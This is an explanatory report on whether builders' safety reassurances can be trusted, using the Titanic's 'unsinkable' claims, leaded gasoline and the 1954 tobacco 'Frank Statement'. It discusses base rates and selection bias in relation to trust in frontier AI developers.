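# The track record of builders' safety reassurances about their own technologies

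## What is a builder's safety reassurance, and what can its track record show?

Firms and public agencies that make hazardous technology usually tell people how safe it is. Some of these statements have proved badly wrong, and six of the failures come up often in arguments about new technology: the liner *Titanic*, which sank in April 1912; leaded gasoline; cigarettes; the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986; the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which a tsunami wrecked in March 2011; and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019. People who distrust the companies building artificial intelligence often cite cases like these as a warning. Whether the cases support that warning depends on what counts as a reassurance and how the cases were chosen.

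### Builders, reassurances and failures

In this report, a *builder* is anyone who designs, makes or operates a technology and gains from its use. The owner, operator and shipyard of the *Titanic* were all its builders, and confidence in one of their offices is weak evidence of what another office knew. Philip Franklin, for example, neither designed nor sailed the ship. He was vice president in the United States of the International Mercantile Marine Company, which owned the White Star Line, the ship's operator. In the United States Senate's *Testimony of Philip Franklin*, from its 1912 inquiry, he said he had no technical knowledge of the ship's safety provisions because the superintendents who dealt with them all worked abroad.

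A *safety reassurance* is a builder's statement to the public, customers or a regulator that a technology or its risk is acceptable. On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies ran a full-page newspaper advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". In the text reproduced by PBS, the sponsors wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." *TIRC Announced*, a sheet in an archive of tobacco industry documents, lists 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors. It also repeats an estimate from court papers that the advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at 43 million Americans. The same sentence in an internal memo would not count as a safety reassurance, nor would a newspaper's praise for the product.

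A reassurance *fails* when harm shows it to be false, either because it had ruled out that kind of harm or because the harm happens at a rate it had denied. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, wrote in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that at this rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight.

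A reassurance does not fail just because harm occurs. If a manufacturer says that one unit in fifty will break, and one in fifty does, the statement has held. A reassurance can also be wrong for years before it leads to harm, and on this definition it counts as having held until then. Feynman compared officials who took earlier safe flights as proof of safety to someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot. A track record based on outcomes will therefore miss some wrong reassurances because their makers were lucky.

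### Four kinds of claim

Reassurances differ in what it takes to show them wrong, and people who lump them together end up arguing past each other.

A single sinking refutes the absolute claim that a ship cannot sink, which popular memory attaches to the *Titanic*. Franklin came close to that claim when he told the Senate inquiry, "during the entire day we considered the ship unsinkable." He was describing his New York office on 15 April 1912, hours after the ship had gone down, so his statement is testimony about a belief, not an advertisement. It still suggests how such a belief can affect the people who hold it. The office received and passed on rumours, including one that the *Titanic* was proceeding slowly to Halifax. Franklin said that a serious loss of life never entered their minds until a telegram reached him at about 6.20 that evening.

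A numerical claim is harder to disprove, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 still allows for an accident. A single accident can only make the number hard to believe. If NASA's managers had been right that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. Working engineers told Feynman that the risk was nearer 1 in 100, which would make that chance better than one in five. Feynman also pointed out that a machine as safe as the managers claimed would produce only a string of perfect flights, from which one could conclude only that the risk was probably smaller than one over the number flown. To support 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, at 95 percent confidence, NASA would have needed roughly 300,000 flights without a loss. No builder of a new machine has that much experience, so the number has to come from calculation or judgment.

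Another kind of reassurance claims that nobody has shown any harm. The sponsors of the Frank Statement wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. A smoker's death from lung cancer does not contradict this, because the claim describes only the state of the evidence. The speaker also chooses what counts as proof. Such a claim can be accurate when made and still mislead, because most readers will take it to mean that the product is safe. How much it should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to find the harm if the harm existed. If a product injures one user in a thousand and the maker tests it on a hundred people, the test will find no injuries about nine times in ten, and the maker can then truthfully report no evidence of harm. If the harm takes decades to appear, as lung cancer does, a short study will miss it even with thousands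 of subjects.

The last kind of reassurance is a promise of conduct, which describes what the builder will do. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said that if the company had any thought or knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow." Only the company's later behaviour can keep or break such a promise, and the company can break it without any accident taking place. Strictly, then, a broken promise is a failed reassurance only if the harm it was supposed to prevent also occurs. Weissman's promise was conditional, and the company itself judged whether the condition had been met, a weakness that recurs in promises of this form. A company that also says there is "no proof" of harm may never have to act on its promise, because if it sees no proof, it has no reason to stop.

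One document can contain several of these at once. The Frank Statement contains a claim that there is no proof of harm, a statement of belief about the product and a pledge that the companies "always will cooperate closely" with those who safeguard public health. Saying that the Frank Statement failed is too coarse, because each claim needs its own test.

### The argument from past failures

The argument from these cases is that builders have wrongly told the public that dangerous things were safe, so the public should place little trust in similar assurances from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the same history in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. One of their examples is Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded gasoline was safe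 and gave himself lead poisoning.

How strong the argument is depends on its conclusion. A single case is enough to show that a builder's word does not settle the matter, and hardly anyone would dispute that. Showing that builders' reassurances usually fail, or fail often enough to discount them heavily, requires a failure rate. Six famous disasters cannot supply one, as an invented example shows.

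In a hypothetical country with 500 dams, the owners of 400 have publicly called them safe, and the owners of the other 100 have said nothing. Over fifty years, 20 dams burst.

| | Burst | Held | Share that burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner called the dam safe | 16 | 384 | 4% |
| Owner said nothing | 4 | 96 | 4% |

The 400 dams in the top row are a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The 4 percent that failed is the *base rate*, the share of the class with a given outcome. Suppose a historian writes a book about the six deadliest floods and finds that in all six the owner had called the dam safe. Readers would come away with a failure rate of six out of six for reassured dams, when the true rate is 16 out of 400. Dams whose owners kept quiet failed at the same rate, so in this country a reassurance doesn't help predict whether a dam will fail.

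If only 20 dam owners in a country ever called their dams safe, and 16 of those dams burst, the failure rate is 80 percent. A historian's book about six dams that burst after such reassurances could be the same whether the rate was 80 percent or 4 percent, because the historian chose those dams for their bad outcomes. This is called *selection on the outcome*. It guarantees a failure rate of 100 percent among the chosen cases, so that rate can't show how often owners' reassurances turn out to be wrong.

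In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) examined a real example, the claim that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied five fast growers (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that the government controlled the unions in each, and concluded that control helped. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions, to 4, for unions that the state had banned or completely controlled, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. In this wider sample, slow-growing countries repressed their workers about as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. She cautioned that so simple a test could not prove the original idea false, but objected that scholars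 who look only at successes collect half the information they need.

Geddes also found a less obvious version. When she looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to go with growth, but East Asia grew much faster than other regions, so picking cases by region came close to picking them by growth. Similarly, picking well-known cases of builders vouching for their products comes close to picking disasters, even if nobody intends it, because a disaster is usually what made the case well known.

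The six cases suggest possible reasons why a reassurance turns out wrong, such as the builder's financial stake in the answer or a regulator's reliance on the builder's own figures. But many builders whose products turned out fine also had a financial stake. Until someone looks for the same features among reassurances that proved correct, a feature the failures share is only a guess at a cause.

### Which class?

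Even when the successes are counted, the base rate depends on which dams are included. Suppose that 50 of the first country's 400 dams used a new design, and that ten of those burst, compared with six of the other 350. The failure rate is then 20 percent for the new design, under 2 percent for the rest, and 4 percent overall. If an engineer proposes another dam of the new design and calls it safe, the owner could correctly cite the overall rate, while the villagers downstream could correctly cite the rate for the new design.

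NASA officials and Richard Feynman disagreed over whether the record of earlier rockets applied to the Shuttle. The range safety officer had looked at all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that helped to lift the Shuttle, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure if the early flights of new designs were excluded, and that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that the officials were inconsistent, because they refused to estimate reliability from the historical record but defended their confidence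 with a sentence that began "Historically".

The officials were partly right, since crewed rockets do get more care and a narrower class is often the better one. But a narrower class holds fewer cases, and NASA had flown far too few crewed missions for their record to support an estimate of 1 in 100,000. Builders will nearly always have some reason to put their product in a class of its own, and sometimes the reason is sound. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on selection bias in case studies, Collier and Mahoney observe that scholarly disputes about such bias tend to get stuck on the right frame of comparison and on how to define the outcome. For reassurances, the outcome could be a disaster or any harm beyond what the builder had admitted, and the two definitions would give different counts.

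People who think fears about AI are overblown use the record of failed warnings to argue the opposite. As algon33 describes the argument in *the doomers were right*, critics predicted ruin from television, coffee shops and textile machines, the world thrived, and so today's alarm deserves little credit. That list has the same defect, because whoever compiles it leaves out the warnings that came true.

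### Five questions for each case

Six disasters can still show in detail how a reassurance came to be wrong, provided we ask the same questions about each: who gave the reassurance, what exactly they claimed, what evidence they based it on, what they knew at the time, and what happened.

The speaker's identity matters because the person giving the reassurance may not be the designer, as with Franklin. The exact words matter because the four kinds of claim fail in different ways, and because people tend to remember hedged statements as absolute ones. The speaker's evidence, meaning what they could cite in support of the claim, is easy to confuse with their knowledge, which also includes anything they had seen and left out. Feynman could not determine what NASA's managers knew. He offered two explanations for their figure: either they wanted to assure the government of success to keep the funds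 coming, or they sincerely believed it and had failed to hear their engineers.

Answering the last question requires a count of exposures as well as a count of harms. One Shuttle lost in 25 flights would count much more heavily against the same reassurance than one lost in 25,000.

The answers are also easier to find for failures than for successes. Franklin testified because the *Titanic* had sunk. Feynman saw the managers' figures because *Challenger* had been lost, and the archive copy of the Frank Statement carries a trial exhibit number from litigation against the tobacco companies. When a reassurance holds, there is usually no investigation or lawsuit to reveal what the builder privately thought at the time.

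## Did anyone promise that the Titanic could not sink?

The White Star Line, which owned and ran the *Titanic*, came close to promising that she could not sink. In the publicity researchers have found from before her first voyage, the company called her unsinkable only with a qualifier. Spoken claims went further, but people wrote most of them down after she sank on 15 April 1912, and historians disagree about how far to trust them.

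The *Titanic* had a nearly identical older sister ship, the *Olympic*, which entered service in 1911. Harland and Wolff of Belfast built both ships and White Star advertised them together, so a claim about the safety of one was in effect a claim about the other.

### The words in print

In September 1910, while the *Olympic* and *Titanic* were under construction, White Star issued a four-page brochure that ended by claiming the ships were "designed to be unsinkable". Taken literally, the phrase describes only the designers' aim, which they could fail to achieve. The *Titanic* researcher George Behe acknowledges this qualifier in *How the Titanic Became 'Unsinkable'* but thinks the intent was unmistakable. Few prospective passengers probably read the phrase as a statement about aims alone.

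The next year a trade journal, *The Shipbuilder*, wrote that the captain could close the watertight doors with an electric switch and "make the vessel practically unsinkable". This praise probably came from White Star. Bill Sauder, an expert on the ships' construction whom Behe consulted, found that the journal had copied much of its text from White Star's sales material, sometimes 50 words at a stretch, unchanged. The *New York Times* had already written of the *Olympic*, in October 1910, that "it is claimed that she will be practically unsinkable and absolutely unburnable."

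Richard Howells, a cultural sociologist, thinks the ship's reputation as unsinkable is largely a later invention. In *The Unsinkable Myth*, Howells (2012) writes that "nobody really called the Titanic 'unsinkable' until after the ship had sunk." He argues that people turned a random accident into a story about pride and punishment, and that this story needed a ship that nobody thought could sink. The *Olympic* had the same safety features and sailed the same route, but he argues that nobody ever called her unsinkable because she stayed afloat. *Titanic myth is sunk* (Connor, 1999) reports that Howells searched the writing of the time and found only three printed uses of the word, two in publicity leaflets and one in *The Shipbuilder*, each qualified by "practically".

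The *Olympic* test fails because the *New York Times* passage is about the *Olympic*. Howells's own search also counts against his stronger claim, since it found two publicity leaflets that describe a ship as practically unsinkable, and those are safety reassurances whatever the public made of them. His more modest claim, that the population as a whole probably did not think of the *Titanic* as a uniquely unsinkable ship before she sailed, is harder to dismiss. The cases Behe gathers in which somebody used the word can show that people made the claim, but not how many travellers had heard it.

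### The remarks people remembered

The most extravagant claims were reported only after the ship had sunk. On 17 April 1912 a newspaper item from Erie, Pennsylvania, quoted a man who recalled Captain Edward Smith boasting, on an earlier voyage of the *Olympic*, that either the *Olympic* or the *Titanic* "could be cut in halves" and both halves would float. Later that month a survivor, Eleanor Cassebeer, said that Thomas Andrews of Harland and Wolff had told her at the table that the *Titanic* would float in three pieces. Another survivor, Elmer Taylor, wrote in 1944 that he had overheard Smith make the same claim on the night of the collision.

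Behe sees no legitimate reason to doubt such accounts, and suggests that Smith may have picked up the idea from Andrews. But there is some reason for doubt, because Smith and Andrews had both died and could not correct anyone, newspapers wanted stories like this, and Taylor was writing 32 years later. The people who told these stories could also have picked up a memorable line about a ship in pieces from one another.

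Statements by people who did not yet know the ship was lost, or had not yet seen a newspaper, are better evidence. Thomson Beattie, a Canadian passenger, told his mother on a postcard that he was "coming home in a new, unsinkable boat." Albert Ervine, who sailed on the *Titanic* as one of Harland and Wolff's staff, watched a test of the watertight doors on 11 April and wrote home that the ship could not sink in a collision with another ship. Alden Caldwell, a survivor, wrote to his parents on 17 April, while the rescue ship *Carpathia* was still at sea, that people had considered the *Titanic* a "non-sinkable" boat.

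The plainest reassurance came from Philip Franklin, whose Senate testimony appeared earlier and who was New York vice president of the shipping group that owned White Star. In the early hours of 15 April, still believing that the ship was afloat, he told the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* that "she is absolutely unsinkable, and it makes no difference what she hits." The Titanic had already sailed, so his claim could not have persuaded anyone to board.

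The evidence suggests that White Star included a qualifier in print and that its officers and passengers tended to drop it in conversation. Harold Sanderson, a director of the company that owned the ship, kept it even in private. In a statement for the minutes of a 22 April board meeting, he said that the directors had believed the two ships "practically unsinkable and absolutely safe for ocean travel".

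### What flooding the ship could survive

The phrase "practically unsinkable" had some basis in engineering. Lord Mersey, the judge who led the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (1912), reported that fifteen watertight walls, or bulkheads, divided the hull into sixteen compartments. According to the inquiry, the designers placed the bulkheads so that the *Titanic* would stay afloat with any two adjoining compartments flooded, as could happen if another ship struck her at a bulkhead. Engineers call the worst conditions they build a system to withstand its *design basis*, and for flooding the *Titanic*'s was two adjoining compartments.

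Mersey wrote in *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect* that the Titanic would have floated with all four of her forward compartments flooded. She could not float if the next compartment back, No. 6 boiler room, flooded as well.

The iceberg pierced her starboard side in several places below the waterline and opened all five. Within ten minutes the water in them stood about 14 feet above the keel, and it was coming in faster than the pumps could have removed it. The weight pulled the bow down. Once No. 6 boiler room had filled, probably within an hour, the bow was low enough for water to pour over the bulkhead behind it into No. 5 boiler room. When No. 5 filled, the water went over the next bulkhead into No. 4, and so on towards the stern. The iceberg had also damaged No. 5, but that leak let in only about as much water as a deck hose, and Mersey thought it made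 no real difference. Five flooded compartments were enough to sink the ship because the bulkheads were too low to hold the water once she tilted.

*The Shipbuilder* had based its claim on the watertight doors. The inquiry's *Findings of the Court* record that somebody on the bridge closed the 12 doors in the engine and boiler rooms straight after the collision, but the ship still sank about two and a half hours later. Mersey thought that she would probably have stayed afloat somewhat longer with the doors open, since some of the water would have run aft and kept the bow slightly higher.

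In *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels*, Mersey concluded that the ship was "efficiently designed and constructed to meet the contingencies which she was intended to meet." He added that the builders could have subdivided her hull further, which would probably have kept her afloat longer, and that the Board of Trade, the government department that regulated shipping, apparently had no real power to make them do so. The reassurance was roughly true of the collisions the designers had planned for, but White Star's customers had no way to learn which collisions those were.

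### Lifeboats for a smaller ship

The Board of Trade did have power over lifeboats. Mersey traced the history of its rules in *Board of Trade's Administration*. In March 1894 the Board issued a table that set the minimum number and size of boats by a ship's tonnage, whatever the number of people on board. The top category, "10,000 and upwards", required 16 boats. A further rule for emigrant ships raised the total capacity required by three-quarters. The largest emigrant steamer then afloat was the *Lucania*, of 12,952 tons. The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons, and the Board had not changed the table in the 18 years since it was issued.

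The Board's rules also treated a well-divided hull as a partial substitute for boats. Under Rule 12, a ship whose watertight compartments satisfied the Board needed only half of the additional boats otherwise required. White Star never asked for this concession, and gave the *Titanic* more boats than the law required. In February 1911 the Board's principal ship surveyor, Mr Archer, drafted a much stricter scale, but with a larger reduction for watertight compartments. Mersey described the aim as building a ship that would be "her own lifeboat". The table shows what each version would have meant for the *Titanic*, at the Board's allowance of 10 cubic feet a person.

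| | Places in boats | Share of the 2,201 aboard | Share of the 3,547 permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum with the Rule 12 concession | 756 | 34% | 21% |
| Legal minimum | 962 | 44% | 27% |
| Carried by the *Titanic* | 1,178 | 54% | 33% |
| Archer's 1911 scale with his discount | 1,750 | 80% | 49% |
| Archer's 1911 scale | 2,493 | 113% | 70% |

So belief in the hull's safety had influenced the regulator as well as the passengers, and even the reform under discussion in 1911 might have left the ship with too few lifeboats. Archer told the inquiry that he had changed his mind since the disaster and would now abolish Rule 12.

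In November 1910, a member of Parliament asked about the *Olympic*'s 14 lifeboats. The government replied, correctly, that she would carry two more boats and that the total capacity exceeded the legal requirement. But that requirement dated from a time when the biggest emigrant ship was less than a third of the *Olympic*'s size.

White Star's confidence also affected how people used the boats the ship had. The *Carpathia* picked up 712 survivors, although the boats had room for 1,178. Mersey gave several reasons why at least eight boats left part-empty, including that many people "did not realise the danger or care to leave the ship at first." Lawrence Beesley, a survivor whom Behe quotes, thought so many stayed on deck because they believed the theory that the ship could not sink. They expected to wait on board for another vessel to take them off.

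### Sir Alfred Chalmers and the clean record

The inquiry asked Sir Alfred Chalmers, who had advised the Board of Trade on nautical matters from 1896 to 1911, why nobody had extended the lifeboat table. According to the inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*, he had looked at the record of casualties, found Atlantic passenger travel "the safest mode of travel in the world", and thought it wrong for the state to impose new rules "as long as the record was a clean one." He also said that ships were getting stronger, that agreed routes and wireless had made the crossing safer, that sixteen boats and the extra ones were as many as a crew could handle quickly, and that owners were already exceeding the rules voluntarily. He said he would not extend the table even after the disaster.

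Some of Chalmers's explanation was reasonable. The crew lowered only 18 of the 20 boats before the ship went down, and the other two floated off, so more boats would not have guaranteed more survivors. But when counsel for the seamen's union pressed him, Chalmers admitted that even full boats would have left many people behind. The number would have been about 1,000. Mersey saw "much force" in the explanation but rejected it, pointing out that some owners had plainly thought the old scale too low.

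The record that Chalmers relied on was real. In *Testimony of Harold A. Sanderson*, Sanderson gave the inquiry White Star's figures, which showed that the line carried 2,179,594 passengers from 1901 to 1911 and lost two, both in a collision in 1909. Adding the *Titanic* raised the number of deaths to 822 and the death rate from about one passenger in a million to one in 2,650.

A rate that a single night can multiply by 400 is a poor guide to the risk of such a night. Passengers on the same ship tend to share its fate, so the relevant number is crossings, not passengers. If White Star carried 1,000 passengers at a time, two million passengers come to a little over 2,000 crossings. Even if one crossing in 2,000 ended in catastrophe, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing none in that many crossings. The years in the record had also been easy ones. Sanderson said that there had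 been very little ice on the Atlantic for some time, whereas in April 1912 there was an extraordinary amount. Hardly any of the voyages had been made by ships of the *Titanic*'s size. Chalmers himself called the step from about 31,000 tons to 45,000 "rather a jump", and suggested consulting an advisory committee because of it.

How safe the record looked also depended on which ships Chalmers counted. Writers on the disaster often repeat that British ships carried 3.5 million passengers over ten years and lost 10. That cannot cover all British shipping. A table of ship losses in Hansard (1912), the record of debates in Parliament, shows 31 passengers lost in ships that foundered or went missing between 1902 and 1905 alone. The *Liverpool Mercury*'s *Past losses with loss of life* (1913) lists the liner *Waratah*, which vanished off Durban in 1909 with 211 people. It was sensible to consider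 Atlantic liners separately, but Chalmers was treating their good fortune as proof that they needed no further protection.

Other officials had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar record. In 1886 a committee of the Board's own officers noted that the Atlantic emigrant trade had enjoyed "remarkable immunity from loss of life", but still recommended that owners carry enough life-saving gear for everyone on board. They were thinking about what would happen to a full ship if it sank. When counsel asked Chalmers whether the disaster held any lessons, he said no, because his department guarded against "ordinary occurrences, not extraordinary".

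Captains had reasoned much as Chalmers did. In *Report of the Court*, Mersey (1912) blamed the collision on "excessive speed" but did not find Smith negligent, since other skilled captains had long kept up their speed near ice and nothing had yet shown the practice to be unsafe.

### The new rules and the second unsinkable ship

By March 1913, new Board of Trade rules required all foreign-going passenger steamers to carry boats for everyone on board and efficient means of lowering them, the board's president, Sydney Buxton, told the Commons (Hansard, 1913). But the rules could not help a ship that sank too fast. In May 1914 the *Empress of Ireland*, which had more than enough lifeboats, sank 14 minutes after a collision in the St Lawrence River, and at least 1,000 people died.

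After the *Titanic* sank, J. Bruce Ismay, White Star's chairman, told an interviewer that there was at present "no such thing as an unsinkable ship" and that he had been among the deluded. White Star then took the *Olympic* out of service and gave her a double steel bottom and more bulkheads. When she left Southampton for New York in April 1913, the *New York Times* reported that her owners declared the changes "to make her unsinkable", without the earlier qualifier "practically". She stayed in service until 1935 and never sank.

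## What did the makers of leaded gasoline and cigarettes tell the public?

The makers of leaded gasoline and cigarettes told the public that their products were safe, as White Star had said of the *Titanic*. The *Titanic* sank in a single night and left hundreds of witnesses, but the harm from leaded gasoline and cigarettes took years to build up and looked like harm from other causes. No doctor could examine one smoker's tumour, or one child who was slow at school, and be certain of the cause. Only studies of large numbers of people could show the damage, and companies in both industries paid for much of the research.

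### Lead in the fuel

Around 1914 Charles Kettering, who later ran research at General Motors, began looking for ways to get more work out of gasoline. An engine uses fuel more efficiently if its pistons squeeze the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark lights it. But if they squeeze it too hard, ordinary gasoline burns violently and causes knock, a hammering that can damage the engine. In 1921 Kettering's colleague Thomas Midgley found that a tiny amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knocking. Gasoline containing it went on sale on 1 February 1923 under the name Ethyl, which did not mention lead.

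People had known since ancient times that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the United States Public Health Service that the new additive was "a serious menace to the public health". He said its production had already poisoned several people and predicted that lead dust would stay close to the ground on busy streets. According to Phillips's popular account, *Thomas Midgley, Jr. may have been the most environmentally disastrous person*, Midgley took all of February 1923 off work because lead fumes had made him ill.

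General Motors told the public that there was no usable alternative to lead, while public health scientists insisted that there were several, according to Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. Kettering's 1925 account partly supports the scientists. He said his team had achieved high compression without knock using alcohols and other fuels, but not with the kind of gasoline that made up most of the supply. The company also had a financial reason to prefer lead. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of a book by Vaclav Smil, reports Smil's explanation that General Motors could not have controlled an industry based on ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. But lead had a practical advantage too, since preventing knock took less than one part tetraethyl lead per thousand parts of gasoline, and far more alcohol.

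### Midgley washes his hands

In October 1924 five workers died and 35 went to hospital after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey. Some of them became violently insane. Men also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on poisonous gases, told the newspapers that the additive was "one of the most dangerous things in the country today", and that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause poisoning and mania among people nearby. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* explains that Henderson wrongly believed at the time that the public would be exposed to the undiluted additive. Drivers were buying it diluted about a thousand to one.

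Midgley answered that fear at a press conference in New York on 30 October. He rubbed tetraethyl lead on his hands, breathed its vapour for about a minute, and told reporters that he could do the same every day without harm, although he had lost a month's work to lead the year before. Even if honest, such a demonstration shows only that one healthy adult did not collapse on the spot, and lead poisoning usually comes from small doses that accumulate over months or years. He later inhaled a lungful of Freon, a refrigerant he had helped to invent, and used it to blow out a candle. Freon was harmless to breathe in that way, but it turned out to damage the ozone layer.

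### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which marketed the additive, suspended sales on 5 May 1925, after motorists had bought about 300 million gallons of the treated fuel. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, chaired a conference in Washington for companies, scientists, health officials and labour organisations. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told them that no federal law allowed his service to stop shipments of such a substance, even if it damaged public health. He did not expect to need that power, because the sellers had made promises about their conduct, which he called "assurances given both to me and to the public".

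A few months earlier, the Bureau of Mines had also reassured the public prematurely, in a statement on its tests of exhaust gas on animals. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the Public Health Service, which had no money for its own study, had left the work to the bureau. Secretary of the Interior Hubert Work, whose department included the bureau, told the conference that people had accepted the statement as final when it was a progress report.

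Henderson made a better case at the conference than he had in the newspapers. According to the U.S. Public Health Service record of his speech, he said tetraethyl lead had killed 11 to 15 people and poisoned 50 to 100 others less severely. He read a letter from a West Virginia man who had helped fill thousands of one-ounce bottles with the concentrated fluid, which sellers emptied into customers' tanks before adding the gasoline. The man had his arms covered in the fluid up to the elbows several times before he knew of any danger.

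But Henderson worried more about lead that nobody would notice. The Bureau of Mines had found that dust in its exhaust-gas chamber was 10 percent lead, and he expected the same to happen in garages. Lead also builds up in the body. Henderson said printers and house painters might already carry as much as their bodies could handle, so a little more from car exhaust could increase the number of poisonings enormously. If he was right, tests on people with little lead in their bodies could miss the danger to people who already carried more.

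Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati doctor who carried out health studies for the Ethyl corporation, argued that the industry should not give up such a valuable product because of opinions about what it might do. He said the company would stop selling it if anyone produced facts showing actual harm. Under this rule, a product counts as safe until someone proves that it does damage. There is a serious argument for the rule, because nobody can prove that a substance will never hurt anyone, and a government that demanded such proof would have to forbid nearly everything new. Henderson's warning about Fifth Avenue had also just shown that an expert's alarm could be mistaken.

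The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven independent specialists, and insisted that only public money pay for their investigation.

### What the committee tested

The committee had about seven months. Its investigators, led by J. P. Leake of the Public Health Service, examined 252 men in Ohio, where some firms were still using Ethyl they had in stock. Clark, who had warned against the additive in 1922, ran the chemical tests for lead. The investigators gave each man a random number so that the doctors couldn't guess what he had handled, and only the doctor who took his work history knew his group.

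The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports measurements of the lead in the men's faeces and counts of their "stippled" red blood cells, whose dark specks can be a sign of lead absorption.

| Men examined | Number | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | 12% had definite stippling |
| Drivers using Ethyl | 77 | 12% had definite stippling; lead in faeces practically the same as above |
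| Garage workers and fuel handlers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | More lead and stippling than the drivers |
| Garage workers and fuel handlers, Ethyl | 57 | More again; 15% excreted at least 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Over 80% exceeded 0.3 mg; over 90% had stippling |

None of the men who used Ethyl showed clear symptoms of lead poisoning. The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that regulations controlled its use and the fuel contained no more lead than the fuel the committee had studied.

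The committee admitted that their sample was small and the exposure, about two years, was short. They wrote that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might eventually lead to poisoning or to less obvious chronic disease. They also understood stippling as a warning sign, describing it as evidence of "a beginning storage of lead" in the garage workers. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a teaching text, attributes the mistake to ignorance, wrongly claiming that nobody at the time understood this.

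A study of this size could easily have missed real harm. If Ethyl made one user in a hundred visibly ill within two years, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that none of the 134 exposed men did. The men were also all well enough to work, and the investigators examined no children, who later turned out to suffer the most.

The committee asked Congress for money so that the government could follow the effects of wider use, and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse." LibreTexts reports that the recommendation was ignored. The regulations that the Public Health Service proposed to the states later that year called for regular medical checks for workers who made the additive. The distributor was to choose at least 40 of the men who mixed it into gasoline and have them examined every few months. Notices at the pump were to tell motorists not to use the fuel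 for cleaning. The regulations did not require anyone to monitor the general public, although the committee had been appointed to study the risk to the public.

According to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

### Kehoe, Patterson and "normal" lead

Because there was no government study, most of the research on lead in gasoline came from Robert Kehoe, who became the Ethyl corporation's medical director and also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the makers of the additive funded. For decades he maintained that lead was a natural part of soil and food, that everyone therefore absorbed some, and that the body got rid of it about as fast as it came in. He believed nobody was at risk below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. Jerome Nriagu (1998) named the demand for proof after Kehoe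 in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data" on Environmental Lead Poisoning*.

The comparison was the weak point in Kehoe's argument. At the 1925 conference he had reported that his control animals, which were meant to have no contact with lead, had absorbed some from the laboratory. Henderson immediately saw this as an illustration of what would happen to the public. The 1926 investigators had a similar problem. They tested ten Public Health Service laboratory workers with no known exposure, found lead in every sample, and concluded that some lead might be present in what they called normal faeces. That was accurate if "normal" meant usual, but people who all live in a contaminated place look normal when compared with one another.

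Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead to work out the age of the Earth. He had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the air, the equipment and his own body kept contaminating his samples. *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965) estimated that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they would have if industry had not spread it. Their blood lead was much nearer to Kehoe's poisoning threshold than to the natural level.

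Patterson's estimate was indirect, because nobody in 1965 could find a population without industrial lead. Better evidence came in 1969, when he and two colleagues reported that the lead in layers of Greenland snow and ice had risen over the centuries, most steeply after 1940.

### The end of leaded gasoline

The United States began to remove lead from gasoline in the 1970s. Rao, following Smil, attributes this more to worries about smog than to worries about lead. Car makers were fitting catalytic converters to clean up exhaust gases, and lead ruins the converters.

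The change also provided the evidence that the 1926 committee had wanted. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels Between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) found that average blood lead in Americans fell by about 37 percent in four years, closely tracking the drop in refiners' use of lead. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

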